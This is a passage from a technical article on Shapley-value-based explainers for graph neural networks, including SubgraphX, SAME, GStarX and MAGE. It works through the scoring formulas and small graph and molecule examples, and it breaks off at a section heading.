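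*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) largely answers this by proving that it is enough to impose the axioms on the subgames of the game in question and on the sums and differences of those subgames. A subgame is what remains when some players are permanently absent. For a GNN with zero-filling, it is the same network applied to the same graph with some nodes permanently blanked out. In the five-node example, blanking nodes 4 and 5 leaves the game with only the 0.6, and blanking nodes 1, 2 and 4 leaves the game with only the 0.3. The derivations above used these two games, so the scores in the example follow from the axioms without reference to any other network.

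## The case for scoring a connected subgraph as one player

The axioms determine every player's score once the players are chosen, but they don't specify what counts as a player. If each node is a player, a candidate subgraph has no score of its own, and its nodes' scores must be combined into one. Yuan and colleagues avoid this step in SubgraphX by treating the whole candidate as a single player. The 2026 overview *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* lists SubgraphX among the refinements of the dominant approach, which is to find the small subgraph that carries the most information about the prediction.

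### Problems with simpler subgraph scores

Yuan and colleagues reject the easiest way to score a candidate, which is to add up the Shapley values of its nodes. They argue that GNNs are very complex, so the importance of nodes or edges does not convert directly into the importance of a subgraph. They don't give an example, but we can base one on the network that Muschalik and colleagues trained to detect benzene rings. Suppose, to simplify, that the six ring carbons together have an effect of 1, that any fewer have no effect, and that nothing else in the molecule matters. Each carbon then has a Shapley value of 1/6, so a candidate with five of the six carbons scores 5/6 by addition, even though those five have no effect without the sixth.

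Another easy score, the network's output for the candidate subgraph alone, leaves out interactions with the rest of the graph. Yuan and colleagues regard message passing as interaction between graph structures, so this score omits much of what the network computes.

The five-node example shows the problem when we limit explanations to two nodes. The connected pairs are {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 5}. The network outputs 0 for each pair alone, so these outputs can't rank the pairs, even though node 3 takes part in both of the network's joint effects. Removing each pair from the full graph lowers the score by 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 respectively. This ties {3, 4} with {2, 3}, although node 4's features never affect the output and node 2's do.

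### The merged-player score

Let the candidate $G_i$ contain $k$ of the graph's $m$ nodes. Its score $\phi(G_i)$ is its ordinary Shapley value in a game with $m-k+1$ players: the candidate and each of the $m-k$ nodes outside it. The candidate's nodes always join a coalition together.

In the five-node example, the candidate {2, 3, 4} is one player, and nodes 1 and 5 are the other two. The candidate joins first in a third of the orders and adds nothing. In a sixth of the orders it joins after node 1 only and adds 0.6, and in another sixth it joins after node 5 only and adds 0.3. In the remaining third it joins last and adds 0.9. Its average contribution is 0 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.45.

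Dividends give the same result with less work. Suppose a set of $t$ nodes has a dividend, and $q$ of those nodes are in the candidate, where $q$ is at least 1. After the merger, the joint effect still needs all $t$ nodes, but the candidate supplies $q$ of them at once. The effect therefore depends on the candidate and the $t-q$ nodes outside it, which makes $t-q+1$ players. The Shapley value splits a dividend equally among the players who produce it, so the candidate receives $1/(t-q+1)$ of it. Dividends of sets that don't overlap the candidate contribute nothing. Writing $C$ for the candidate's set of nodes, the full score is

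$$\phi(C) = \sum_{T \cap C \neq \emptyset} \frac{d(T)}{|T \setminus C| + 1}$$

Kępczyński and Skibski (2025) give the same weight in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* and call the score the Merge Shapley value. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) also derives this weight from probabilities. In that derivation, each node outside the candidate is present independently with the same probability $p$. The candidate completes the joint effect if the effect's other $t-q$ nodes are all present, which has probability $p^{t-q}$. Averaging this probability over $p$ from 0 to 1 gives $1/(t-q+1)$ again.

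The table applies the formula to the three connected candidates of three nodes.

| Candidate | Share of the 0.6 from {1, 2, 3} | Share of the 0.3 from {3, 5} | Merged-player score | Sum of node scores | Output alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| {3, 4, 5} | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| {2, 3, 4} | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |

All three scores rank {1, 2, 3} first, but they differ on the other two candidates. Adding up node scores puts {2, 3, 4} second, although it contains only some of the nodes needed for each joint effect. The merged-player score puts {3, 4, 5} second, because it contains every node needed for the 0.3 effect. The merged-player scores for the four connected pairs are 0.3, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.15, so {2, 3} scores highest, whereas the other measures gave ties.

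If a candidate holds $q$ of the $t$ nodes that share a dividend, the sum of its node scores includes $q/t$ of that dividend, while a merged player receives $1/(t-q+1)$ of it. The two fractions are equal when $q=1$ or $q=t$. For values of $q$ in between, $q/t$ is larger, because $q(t-q+1)-t = (q-1)(t-q)$ is positive. The scores for the benzene ring, whose six carbons have a joint effect of 1, are as follows.

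| Ring carbons in the candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of node scores | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Merged-player score | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |

The sixth carbon doubles the merged-player score but raises the sum by only a sixth of the total. Merged-player scores therefore strongly favour completing a ring once a search has found most of it. This is probably the best argument for merging, since a subgraph explanation is meant to show a recognisable motif.

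The advantage exists only if the network has joint effects among three or more nodes. Kępczyński and Skibski consider games in which all value comes from pairs of players joined by an edge, and note that merging then gives exactly the sum of the individual Shapley values. The benzene network does have larger joint effects, but merging would add little for a network that mostly counted bonds between particular pairs of atoms. When a set of nodes has a negative dividend, the comparison reverses, and a merged player that holds only part of that set loses less than the sum of the individual Shapley values does.

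### A tie that merging cannot break

Kępczyński and Skibski also give an example against merging. Players A and B together produce one unit of a good, C and D together produce another, and no other cooperation has any effect. Merging gives {A, B} a score of 1 because the pair produces a whole unit by itself. It also gives {A, C} a score of 1, half of each unit, although A and C produce nothing by themselves.

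The two pairs contribute differently. {A, B} produces a unit without C and D, whereas {A, C} produces nothing without B and D. But removing {A, C} from the full game loses both units, while removing {A, B} loses only one. Adding up individual Shapley values gives the same tie.

Kępczyński and Skibski propose the Union Shapley value instead. It removes the members of a group one at a time and adds up the Shapley value each has in the remaining game. Every dividend then counts once, with weight $1/t$, however many of its players are in the group. The pair {A, B} gets 1/2 and {A, C} gets 1.

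The Union Shapley value measures how much is lost when a group leaves, which may be what someone protecting a power grid needs to know. It is less helpful for choosing a subgraph. In the five-node example, {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 4} all have a Union Shapley value of 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35, because each contains node 3, which is needed for both joint effects. The merged-player score separates them and ranks the candidate with the completed trio first. Still, the tie between {A, B} and {A, C} shows that a high merged-player score can come from one complete motif or from fragments of several.

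### How SubgraphX searches

Most graphs have too many connected subgraphs to score them all, so SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the search tree is the whole input graph, and every other position in the tree is a connected subgraph. Each step down the tree removes one node and all its edges.

When pruning a node splits the graph, SubgraphX keeps the largest connected piece and discards the rest. The table lists the five possible first steps in the five-node example, with the exact score of each resulting subgraph treated as one player.

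| Node pruned | What remains | Piece kept | Merged-player score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2, 3, 4, 5} | {2, 3, 4, 5} | 0.6 |
| 2 | {1} and {3, 4, 5} | {3, 4, 5} | 0.5 |
| 3 | {1, 2} and {4, 5} | {1, 2} | 0.3 |
| 4 | {1, 2, 3} and {5} | {1, 2, 3} | 0.75 |
| 5 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 0.75 |

Pruning node 3 leaves two pieces of equal size, and the table is based on the search keeping the first. The search chooses between pieces only by size, so if a step cuts a three-atom nitro group off from a larger piece, that branch of the search loses the nitro group, however much it matters to the prediction.

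Other branches may keep it. One can reduce a connected graph to any of its connected parts by removing suitable outer nodes one at a time, so the complete tree contains every connected subgraph. SubgraphX explores only a fraction of that tree, and needs a rule for deciding where to go next. For each possible pruning step $a$ from a state $\mathcal{N}$, it stores four numbers:

- $C$, how often the search has taken the step
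- $W$, the total of the final scores that the search reached after taking it
- $Q = W/C$, the average of those final scores
- $R$, the merged-player score of the subgraph that the step leads to.

The search takes the step with the highest value of $Q + U$, where

$$U(\mathcal{N}, a) = \lambda\, R(\mathcal{N}, a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(\mathcal{N}, b)}}{1 + C(\mathcal{N}, a)}$$

The sum counts all visits to steps from the same state. $U$ is large for steps that lead to a high-scoring subgraph and that the search has rarely taken, so it encourages exploration. $Q$ is large for steps that have led to good results before. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and Yuan and colleagues use 5 or 10 depending on the model.

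Each iteration starts at the root and continues until the subgraph is no larger than the size cap $B$, which Yuan and colleagues write as $N_{\min}$ although it is a maximum. The final subgraph is a leaf of the tree. For every step on the path, the search adds this leaf's score to $W$ and 1 to the count $C$.

Suppose the cap is three nodes, $\lambda$ is 10, and the search breaks ties by pruning the node with the fewest neighbours or, if nodes are still tied, the one with the lowest number. At the start all counts are zero, so $U$ and $Q$ are zero for every step, whatever the scores in the table. The search therefore uses the tie-break to prune node 1 and then node 2, leaving {3, 4, 5}, which has a score of 0.5.

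In the next iteration, pruning node 1 from the root has a value of 0.5 + 10 × 0.6 × 1/2 = 3.5. A step that the search has not yet taken has a value of ten times its score in the table, so pruning node 4 or node 5 has a value of 7.5. The search breaks the tie by pruning node 5, which has fewer neighbours. This leaves {1, 2, 3, 4}, from which the search prunes node 1 and ends at {2, 3, 4}, with a score of 0.45.

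In the third iteration, pruning node 4 has the value 10 × 0.75 × √2 ≈ 10.6. The value of pruning node 5 again is only about 5.8, because the search has already tried it. So the search prunes node 4 and arrives at {1, 2, 3}, the best three-node candidate. In this small example, the scores $R$ and the visit counts matter far more than the averages $Q$.

On real graphs, Yuan and colleagues run 20 iterations and return the leaf with the highest score. They note that one can also take subgraphs of a particular size from inside the tree. The code in DIG, the software library where they published SubgraphX, similarly chooses the highest-scoring subgraph within the size cap from everything the search has explored. If two subgraphs tie, it takes the smaller one. With a cap of four nodes, it would therefore choose {1, 2, 3} over {1, 2, 3, 4}, which has the same score but includes the useless node 4.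 When different sequences of steps lead to the same subgraph, DIG combines them into one state so that it can reuse the score.

SubgraphX also limits the search by considering at most 12 nodes to prune from each state, chosen by their number of neighbours. It can start with the nodes that have the fewest neighbours, which usually trims the graph from the outside, or with those that have the most, which tends to break the graph into pieces and reach small subgraphs in fewer steps. Yuan and colleagues found that the second option was faster but gave somewhat worse explanations, and they used the first for all but one of their models.

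### How SubgraphX estimates a score

Each state in the tree needs a merged-player score, and calculating it exactly takes a lot of computation. If a candidate has 6 of a molecule's 30 atoms, the other 24 can form about 17 million coalitions, and the network has to run twice for each, with and without the candidate. SubgraphX reduces this work in two ways.

For a network with $L$ layers, SubgraphX limits the players to the candidate and the nodes in its $L$-hop neighbourhood, because Yuan and colleagues reason that a subgraph "mostly interacts" with nodes in that range. It sets the features of all nodes further away to zero in every run. With three layers, as in their experiments, the neighbourhood can cover most of a small molecule, but in a long chain it leaves many nodes out. The limit can miss some interactions, because joint effects can span up to $2L$ edges. In the five-node example,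 which has one layer, node 5 is outside the neighbourhood of {1, 2, 3}, so the candidate loses its 0.15 share of the effect of {3, 5}.

SubgraphX then replaces the sum over all coalitions with an average over a sample. It draws a coalition of neighbouring nodes, zero-fills every node that is in neither the coalition nor the candidate, and runs the network. It runs the network again with the candidate's nodes zero-filled too, and subtracts the second predicted probability from the first. After $T$ draws, the estimate is

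$$\phi(G_i) \approx \frac{1}{T} \sum_{j=1}^{T} \big(f(S_j \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S_j)\big)$$

Yuan and colleagues set $T$ to 100 for all datasets. A plain average estimates the Shapley value only if each coalition is drawn as often as it would occur in a random joining order. Shuffling the players and taking those ahead of the candidate meets this condition. For {2, 3, 4} in the five-node example, both other useful nodes are within one hop, so the restriction to neighbours has no effect. Each draw then gives 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, and the average over many draws approaches 0.45.

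With 100 draws and two runs per draw, one score takes 200 runs of the network, so scoring 12 possible steps from a single state takes 2,400. The method needs only the network's outputs, not its parameters or gradients, so it works for any kind of GNN. It also extends to predictions about a single node, where the search starts from the node's $L$-hop neighbourhood instead of the whole graph and never zero-fills the node itself.

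### When two separate motifs matter

SubgraphX always returns a single connected subgraph, which is a problem if the prediction depends on two parts of the graph that are far apart. Ye and colleagues designed SAME to deal with this. Their example is a graph with two important groups of nodes, linked only through an unimportant node. A connected explanation can include both groups only if it also includes the unimportant node, so under a tight size limit it has to leave out an important one.

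The gap can be much wider in a real molecule. In 1,4-dinitrobenzene, two nitro groups are attached to opposite corners of a benzene ring, and the shortest path between them runs through four ring carbons. Suppose a network outputs 1 if both groups are complete and 0 otherwise, and the explanation is limited to six atoms. The two nitro groups contain six atoms in total, so they score 1 when merged into one player. A connected candidate of six atoms can include one whole nitro group and three carbons, but cannot reach the other group. It contains three of the six nitro atoms, so it scores 1/(6 − 3 + 1) = 1/4. A connected candidate that includes both nitrogens has no room for any oxygens and scores only 1/5.

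More searching would not help, because SubgraphX's tree does not contain the best explanation. How much this matters depends on how the two groups work together. If each group added 0.5 to the output independently, a connected candidate containing one of them would score 0.5. If either group were enough for an output of 1, the candidate would score 0.75, since it would add nothing only in the quarter of orders where all three atoms of the other group joined before it. The two groups together score 1 in all three cases, so a candidate containing only one group does worst when the network needs both.

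Raising the size limit would let a connected explanation include both groups, but in 1,4-dinitrobenzene the explanation would need ten atoms. Four of them would be irrelevant to this network, and a reader could not tell which four.

### How SAME grows and combines pieces

In their slides on SAME, Ye and colleagues describe the goal as keeping important nodes while avoiding irrelevant ones. SAME also uses Monte Carlo tree search and the sampled score that treats a subgraph as one player and considers only nearby nodes, but its search runs in the opposite direction and has two stages.

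The first stage grows connected pieces with a tree search that starts from an empty set. Each iteration begins with a random untried node or, once every node has been tried, the one with the highest score. The search then adds one neighbouring node at a time, so the piece stays connected, and chooses among the neighbours with essentially the same $Q + U$ rule as SubgraphX. When the piece reaches a maximum size, the search stops adding nodes and updates the averages and counts along the path. After 20 iterations, every piece in the tree goes into a pool, including the smaller intermediate ones.

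The second stage combines pieces from the pool, using only the $K$ with the highest scores. Ye and colleagues set $K$ to 7 for all their datasets. A new tree again starts from an empty set, but each step adds a whole piece instead of a node. SAME treats any combination as one player, even if its pieces do not touch, and scores it as before. The search stops adding pieces when the explanation reaches its size limit. After ten iterations, SAME returns the combination with the highest score, unless a single piece from the first stage scores higher.

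Growing a subgraph from single nodes also takes less computation. To reduce a 25-atom molecule to three atoms, SubgraphX may have to prune as many as 22 atoms and score several candidates at every step, while SAME only has to add three. Ye and colleagues report that SAME is much faster than SubgraphX as a result.

In the five-node example with a limit of four nodes, the connected candidate with the highest score is {1, 2, 3, 4}, at 0.75. Combining the two pieces {1, 2, 3} and {5} gives 0.9, the network's full output, because together they contain every node that matters and leave out node 4.

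But SAME may fail to find this combination. If pieces can have up to three nodes and the first stage finds all of them, the seven with the highest exact scores are {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5}, {2, 3}, {2, 3, 4}, {3}, {3, 4} and {1, 2}. Six of the seven contain node 3. Node 5 alone scores only 0.15 and doesn't make the list, so no combination of listed pieces gives {1, 2, 3, 5}. SAME's best score within four nodes is 0.75, the same as SubgraphX's. Because the filter ranks pieces by their individual scores, overlapping versions of one strong motif can crowd out a piece that would be valuable as an addition. If all pieces were single nodes, all five would pass the filter and the second stage could assemble {1, 2, 3, 5}.

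Ye and colleagues give a theorem that bounds how far the explanation found by their search can fall short of the best possible one. The theorem applies if scores do not drop too sharply near the best explanation and the search tree divides the possible explanations into cells that shrink with depth. After $n$ expansions, the shortfall is at most the size of the cells at a depth that grows with $n$. If each level of the tree shrinks the cells by a constant factor, the shortfall decreases polynomially with $n$, or exponentially if few explanations come close to the best one. They argue that pruning cannot benefit from this guarantee when the best explanation has two disconnected pieces, because the search never converges on it.

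The theorem covers an idealised search that never expands a cell that its upper bound has ruled out. SAME instead follows averages and visit counts, and it filters the pieces between its two stages. The theorem makes it plausible that a finer search gets closer to the best explanation, but it doesn't establish how close SAME gets on a given molecule with 20 iterations in one stage and 10 in the other.

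### One piece or several

Allowing several pieces can raise but not lower the best available score, because every connected explanation is still an option. The objection is that disconnected explanations are harder to read. Ye and colleagues found that SAME achieved its best fidelity (the drop in the predicted probability after removing the explanation) on most of their datasets when they set the maximum piece size to one node. However, the explanations could then consist of single nodes scattered across the graph, which people usually found hard to interpret.

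The researchers responded by adjusting the maximum piece size and $K$ until the pictures of the explanations looked more intuitive. The maximum piece size ranges from two nodes for the MUTAG molecules to five for BBBP, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain. The readability of SAME's explanations therefore depends partly on a choice made by eye, and anyone applying the method to a new kind of graph has to make that choice again.

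The Graph-SST2 sentence "a carefully structured scream of consciousness that is tortured and unsettling -- but unquestionably alive" shows why the extra freedom can be worth having. The favourable words are at opposite ends, and "but" reverses the effect of the unfavourable words between them. Ye and colleagues criticise SubgraphX's explanation for omitting "but", because without it "tortured" and "unsettling" should count against the favourable prediction. For a molecule whose effect comes from one ring, however, a single connected piece is simpler and loses nothing.

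A compromise is to allow several pieces but set a minimum size for each. SAME sets only a maximum, so it can include a separate single node alongside a larger piece whenever that raises the score. In 1,4-dinitrobenzene, a minimum of three atoms would still allow both nitro groups but exclude stray carbons.

### Uses since 2025

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Based Concurrency Bug Detection and Localization*, apply SubgraphX outside chemistry and language, to locate concurrency bugs in computer programs. These bugs can occur when several threads access the same data without proper coordination, for example when two threads update a counter at the same moment. Their system, Convul, turns a program into a graph whose nodes are pieces of code and whose edges show how execution and data flow between them. Additional edges link operations that coordinate threads, such as locking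 and unlocking a shared variable. A GNN predicts whether the program contains a concurrency bug. SubgraphX then selects the part of the graph behind the prediction, and Convul translates that part back into lines of code.

A connected subgraph suits this task because such bugs typically come from several statements acting together. A single suspicious line may be harmless until one sees that another thread changes the same variable. Feng and colleagues also changed the selection rule, so that the search takes the step with the highest value of

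$$Q + (\theta + 1)\,U, \qquad \theta = \alpha N_{ce} + \beta N_{bn}$$

Here $N_{ce}$ is the number of coordination edges in the subgraph, $N_{bn}$ is the number of nodes in sections of code where one thread can block another, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable weights. The change directs more of the search to code that coordinates threads and leaves the merged-player score the same. Convul's subgraphs overlapped with the labelled bugs more than the results of five other methods did, but the average overlap was below 15%.

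The new rule makes sense for finding bugs, since programmers know where concurrency bugs tend to be. It would be riskier for explaining the GNN itself, because a search that favours locks would be less likely to reveal that the network had learned to rely on something irrelevant, such as variable names.

The graph-learning library DGL has made the method easier to apply by including SubgraphX. Its defaults of 20 iterations, 12 pruning options per state and 100 samples per score match the settings Yuan and colleagues used. By default, though, it prunes the nodes with the most neighbours first, which is faster but gave worse explanations in their comparison. DGL's HeteroSubgraphX extends the method to graphs with several types of nodes and edges.

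*FSX* (2026) also uses compact candidate subgraphs, but finds them by perturbing the messages inside the GNN rather than treating it as a black box. It identifies the messages that matter most to the prediction and maps them back to the input graph to obtain the candidates. It then plays a cooperative game inside each candidate to score individual nodes, so the players are nodes again and the subgraph only determines which nodes take part.

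## The case for letting only connected nodes cooperate

SubgraphX and SAME change what counts as a player but still weight coalitions by size alone, which Zhang and colleagues consider a poor fit for graphs. Their explainer GStarX, like several others, replaces the Shapley value with a rule that lets nodes produce a joint effect only when edges connect them.

### Why the edges might matter

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a review that begins "is still quite good-natured" and contains "not a bad way to spend an hour". In the sentence's graph, "not" is connected to "good" only through "bad". The Shapley value of "good" still includes what the word adds to coalitions that contain "not" but lack "bad". Zhang and colleagues argue that the pair "not good" in these coalitions lowers the credit for "good", although the sentence never negates that word. Letting "not" and "good" interact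 only when "bad" is also present would keep "not" paired with "bad".

On this sentence, GStarX gave "good" a normalised score of 0.1152, while GraphSVX, which estimates the Shapley values of nodes by regression, gave it 0.0371. The two methods differ in more than their weights, so we can't attribute the gap to the edges alone. The higher score also matches how a person reads the sentence, but the network may process it differently.

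The two main alternatives to the Shapley value are the Myerson value and the Hamiache-Navarro value, which GStarX uses. In a path of three nodes, 1–2–3, node 1 can join four coalitions, and the three values average its marginal contributions to them with different weights.

| Coalition that node 1 joins | none | {2} | {3} | {2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Myerson value | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
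| Hamiache-Navarro value | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

Neither alternative gives any weight to node 1 joining node 3 alone, because no edge connects them. The Hamiache-Navarro value also gives less weight to node 1 joining {2, 3}. Zhang and colleagues justify this lower weight by the distance between nodes 1 and 3.

### The Myerson value

The economist Roger Myerson introduced his value in 1977 for people who can cooperate only if they can communicate. Tarkowski, Michalak and colleagues (2018), in *Game-theoretic Network Centrality*, review it along with its many descendants. Two people can communicate if they share an edge or if a chain of other members of their coalition links them. A coalition that falls into separate connected pieces therefore earns only what the pieces earn independently:

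$$v_G(S) = \sum_{K \in \mathcal{K}(S)} v(K)$$

Here $\mathcal{K}(S)$ is the set of connected pieces of $S$. The function $v_G$ defines the graph-restricted game, and the Myerson value is the Shapley value of that game.

In the five-node example with zero-filling, nodes 3 and 5 produce 0.3 without node 4. In the restricted game, they are disconnected and contribute 0 unless node 4 connects them. The dividend of 0.3 therefore belongs to {3, 4, 5}, and each of these nodes gets 0.1. The dividend of 0.6 for {1, 2, 3} doesn't change. The Myerson values of nodes 1 to 5 are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Node 4 now gets credit for connecting nodes 3 and 5, even though its features don't affect the network's output.

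Myerson proved that two axioms determine his value. Component efficiency requires the scores in each connected piece of the whole graph to add up to the game's value for that piece. Fairness requires that removing an edge change the scores of the two nodes it joined by the same amount.

We can derive the scores in the example from these axioms. Let $x_1$ to $x_5$ be the unknown scores. Cutting the edge 3–4 leaves {1, 2, 3}, which earns 0.6, and {4, 5}, which earns nothing. On the cut path, node 3 scores 0.2 and node 4 scores 0, so fairness requires $x_3 - 0.2 = x_4$. Cutting the other three edges gives three more equations:

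$$x_1 = x_2, \qquad x_2 = x_3 - 0.1, \qquad x_4 = x_5$$

Component efficiency also requires the five scores to sum to 0.9, and the only solution is 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The scores on the shorter paths follow from the same two axioms, starting from a graph with no edges, where each node's score is its value on its own.

The restriction also saves computation, because the scores depend only on the values of connected sets. Tarkowski and colleagues give a formula that works set by set. If a connected set $K$ has $s$ members and $b$ neighbouring nodes outside it, its value adds to each member's score and counts against each neighbour's:

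$$\text{member: } +\frac{(s-1)!\,b!}{(s+b)!}\,v(K) \qquad\qquad \text{neighbour: } -\frac{s!\,(b-1)!}{(s+b)!}\,v(K)$$

Node 4 gains 0.25 from the connected sets it belongs to and loses 0.15 as a neighbour of {1, 2, 3}, which leaves 0.1. A path of 30 nodes has only 465 connected sets out of about a billion coalitions. But the reduction depends on the graph, and if 29 nodes are each linked only to one hub, more than 500 million sets are connected.

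Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, used connectedness to save computation on text and images. C-Shapley scores a word only by what it adds to connected runs of nearby words. They treat this score as an approximation to the Shapley value and prove that the error is small if unconnected words are nearly independent given the words between them. They also state that C-Shapley equals the Myerson value when it covers the whole graph and when the score of any disconnected set is the sum of its connected pieces' scores.

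Zhang and colleagues found that this link holds only in part. C-Shapley gives a connected set $U$ the weight $2/\big((|U|+2)(|U|+1)|U|\big)$, which is the member's weight above with $b = 2$. This weight is correct for a run of words in the middle of a sentence, which has one neighbour on each side. For node 1 in the three-node path, the C-Shapley weights are 1/3, 1/12, 0 and 1/30, which add up to less than a half, whereas the Myerson weights add up to 1. Using each set's actual number of neighbours corrects the weights.

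### The Hamiache-Navarro value

Zhang and colleagues find Myerson's fairness axiom unrealistic, so they prefer a value that the game theorists Gérard Hamiache and Florian Navarro published in 2020. In the film review, "quite" is connected only to "good", while "good" has other neighbours. If the edge between them were removed, "quite" would be isolated, so Zhang and colleagues think it should lose more than "good" does.

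The Hamiache-Navarro value starts from the surplus that a connected coalition $S$ produces with a neighbouring node $j$:

$$p(j, S) = v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) - v(\{j\})$$

It then builds an associated game, in which each connected coalition receives a fraction $\tau$ of its surplus with every neighbour:

$$v^*(S) = v(S) + \tau \sum_{j \in \partial S} p(j, S)$$

Here $\partial S$ is the set of nodes outside $S$ that have a neighbour in $S$. A disconnected coalition gets the sum of the new values of its connected pieces. Repeating this step, starting from $v^*$, until the values stop changing gives a limit game. A node's score is the value of that node alone in the limit game. The limit doesn't depend on $\tau$ if $\tau$ is small enough.

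In the five-node example with $\tau = 0.1$, the coalition {1, 2} starts at 0 and has a surplus of 0.6 with node 3, so its value after one round is 0.06. The coalition {2, 3} also rises to 0.06 because of its surplus with node 1, and {3, 4} and {4, 5} each rise to 0.03. Single nodes stay at 0. In the second round, node 1 rises to 0.006, a tenth of its surplus of 0.06 with node 2. Node 2 rises to 0.012 because it has a surplus of 0.06 with each of its two neighbours.

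| Node | After round 1 | After round 2 | Limit | Myerson value | Shapley value (zero-filling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.225 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

Letting only connected nodes cooperate favours nodes in the middle of a joint effect. Node 2 ranks first, ahead of node 3, even though node 3 takes part in both effects. Node 4 ties with node 1, although the network uses node 1's features but not node 4's.

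Removing an edge also doesn't change these scores in the way Zhang and colleagues want. Without the edge 1–2, the 0.6 is lost and nodes 1 and 2 both score 0. Node 1, now isolated, loses 0.15, while the better-connected node 2 loses 0.3, which is the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues suggest for "quite" and "good". If the effect needed only the two nodes at the ends of the edge, they would lose equal amounts, as under the Myerson value.

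The Hamiache-Navarro value also gives odd weights for the middle node of the three-node path, node 2. The weight is 1/2 for node 2 joining nobody, 1/2 for it joining both neighbours, and zero for it joining only one neighbour, even though that pair is connected.

Zhang and colleagues also support their choice by analogy with message passing. Neighbours share surplus round after round, and for single nodes the update has the same form as a layer that sums messages. But a GNN stops after $L$ layers, whereas the sharing continues to a limit, and the resemblance doesn't show that the resulting scores describe the network better.

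### How GStarX uses it

GStarX treats nodes as players and deletes absent nodes. Its value function is the predicted probability for the remaining subgraph minus the average prediction over the dataset. For graphs of up to ten nodes, it computes the Hamiache-Navarro value exactly. For a larger graph with n nodes, it samples n subgraphs of fewer than ten nodes each and averages each node's scores over the samples that include it. The molecules in MUTAG have about 18 atoms on average, so the scores for most of them come from these smaller subgraphs.

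Subtracting the average prediction can change the ranking of nodes in a restricted game. In an unrestricted game, subtracting a constant $c$ from the value of every non-empty coalition lowers every Shapley value by $c/n$, so the order stays the same. In a restricted game, $c$ is subtracted once for each separate piece of a coalition. On the three-node path, both end nodes then lose $c/2$ and the middle node loses nothing, under either the Myerson or the Hamiache-Navarro value. With an average prediction of 0.6, each end node would lose 0.3 for reasons unrelated to the particular molecule or sentence being explained.

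GStarX then returns the nodes with the highest scores, up to a chosen share of the graph. It uses edges only to score the nodes, so the ones it returns need not be connected. In the five-node example, the top three could be nodes 2, 3 and 4, for which the network outputs 0.

In one mutagenic molecule, GStarX selected the oxygens of the nitro groups but not the nitrogens. The network gave a higher probability of mutagenicity for these oxygens alone than for the complete groups, so the selection may well be faithful to the network. SubgraphX could not have returned it, because SubgraphX returns only connected subgraphs and the oxygens are not connected without the nitrogen. The result is still awkward for GStarX, which Zhang and colleagues introduced partly as a better way to recognise the nitrogen's importance.

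### Scoring pairs with the Myerson-Taylor index

A node's score doesn't show which other nodes the node interacts with. In *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*, Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) keep Myerson's restricted game but score sets of up to $k$ nodes. The resulting Myerson-Taylor index equals the Myerson value when $k = 1$. Their explainer, MAGE, uses $k = 2$, so it scores single nodes and pairs.

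The score of a pair is based on how much more the two nodes add to a coalition $T$ together than separately:

$$\delta_{ij}(T) = v_G(T \cup \{i, j\}) - v_G(T \cup \{i\}) - v_G(T \cup \{j\}) + v_G(T)$$

The index averages this quantity over coalitions, with weights that make all the scores add up to the prediction. A single node's score is its own dividend, and the dividend of each larger coalition in the restricted game is split equally among the pairs of nodes in that coalition. In the five-node example, each pair within {1, 2, 3} gets 0.2 and each pair within {3, 4, 5} gets 0.1, so the six scores add up to 0.9.

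MAGE estimates these scores from 200 random joining orders. It then looks for up to $m$ connected subgraphs that don't overlap and contain at most $M$ nodes in total. A subgraph's score is the sum of the scores inside it, and an integer-programming solver maximises the sum of the subgraphs' absolute scores. A setting lets the user include negative interactions, which can reveal a part of the graph that counts against the prediction. SubgraphX is not designed to look for such parts. MAGE also computes its scores only once per graph, whereas a tree search computes a new score for every candidate.

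If a subgraph contains $q$ of the $t$ nodes behind a dividend, MAGE counts $q(q-1)/(t(t-1))$ of that dividend toward the subgraph's score. For five of the six carbons in the benzene ring, this fraction is 2/3, between the 1/2 for a merged player and the 5/6 from adding up Shapley values. If limited to four nodes in the five-node example, MAGE would choose {1, 2, 3, 4}. This subgraph scores 0.7, but 0.1 of that comes from the pair {3, 4}, which has no effect without node 5.

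Pairs that lie in different subgraphs don't count, which makes sense if the motifs act independently. Bui and colleagues show a molecule in which MAGE was the only method they compared that highlighted both nitro groups. MAGE would do worse on a network that outputs 1 only if both nitro groups of 1,4-dinitrobenzene are complete. In the restricted game, this effect also requires the ring carbons that link the groups, so those carbons receive part of the credit. With a limit of six atoms, the two nitro groups as separate subgraphs would score about 0.18, while one nitro group with three ring carbons would score about 0.24. MAGE can return several pieces, but here it would choose the second option, which leaves out one of the nitro groups.

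### GraphEXT and the other coalitions

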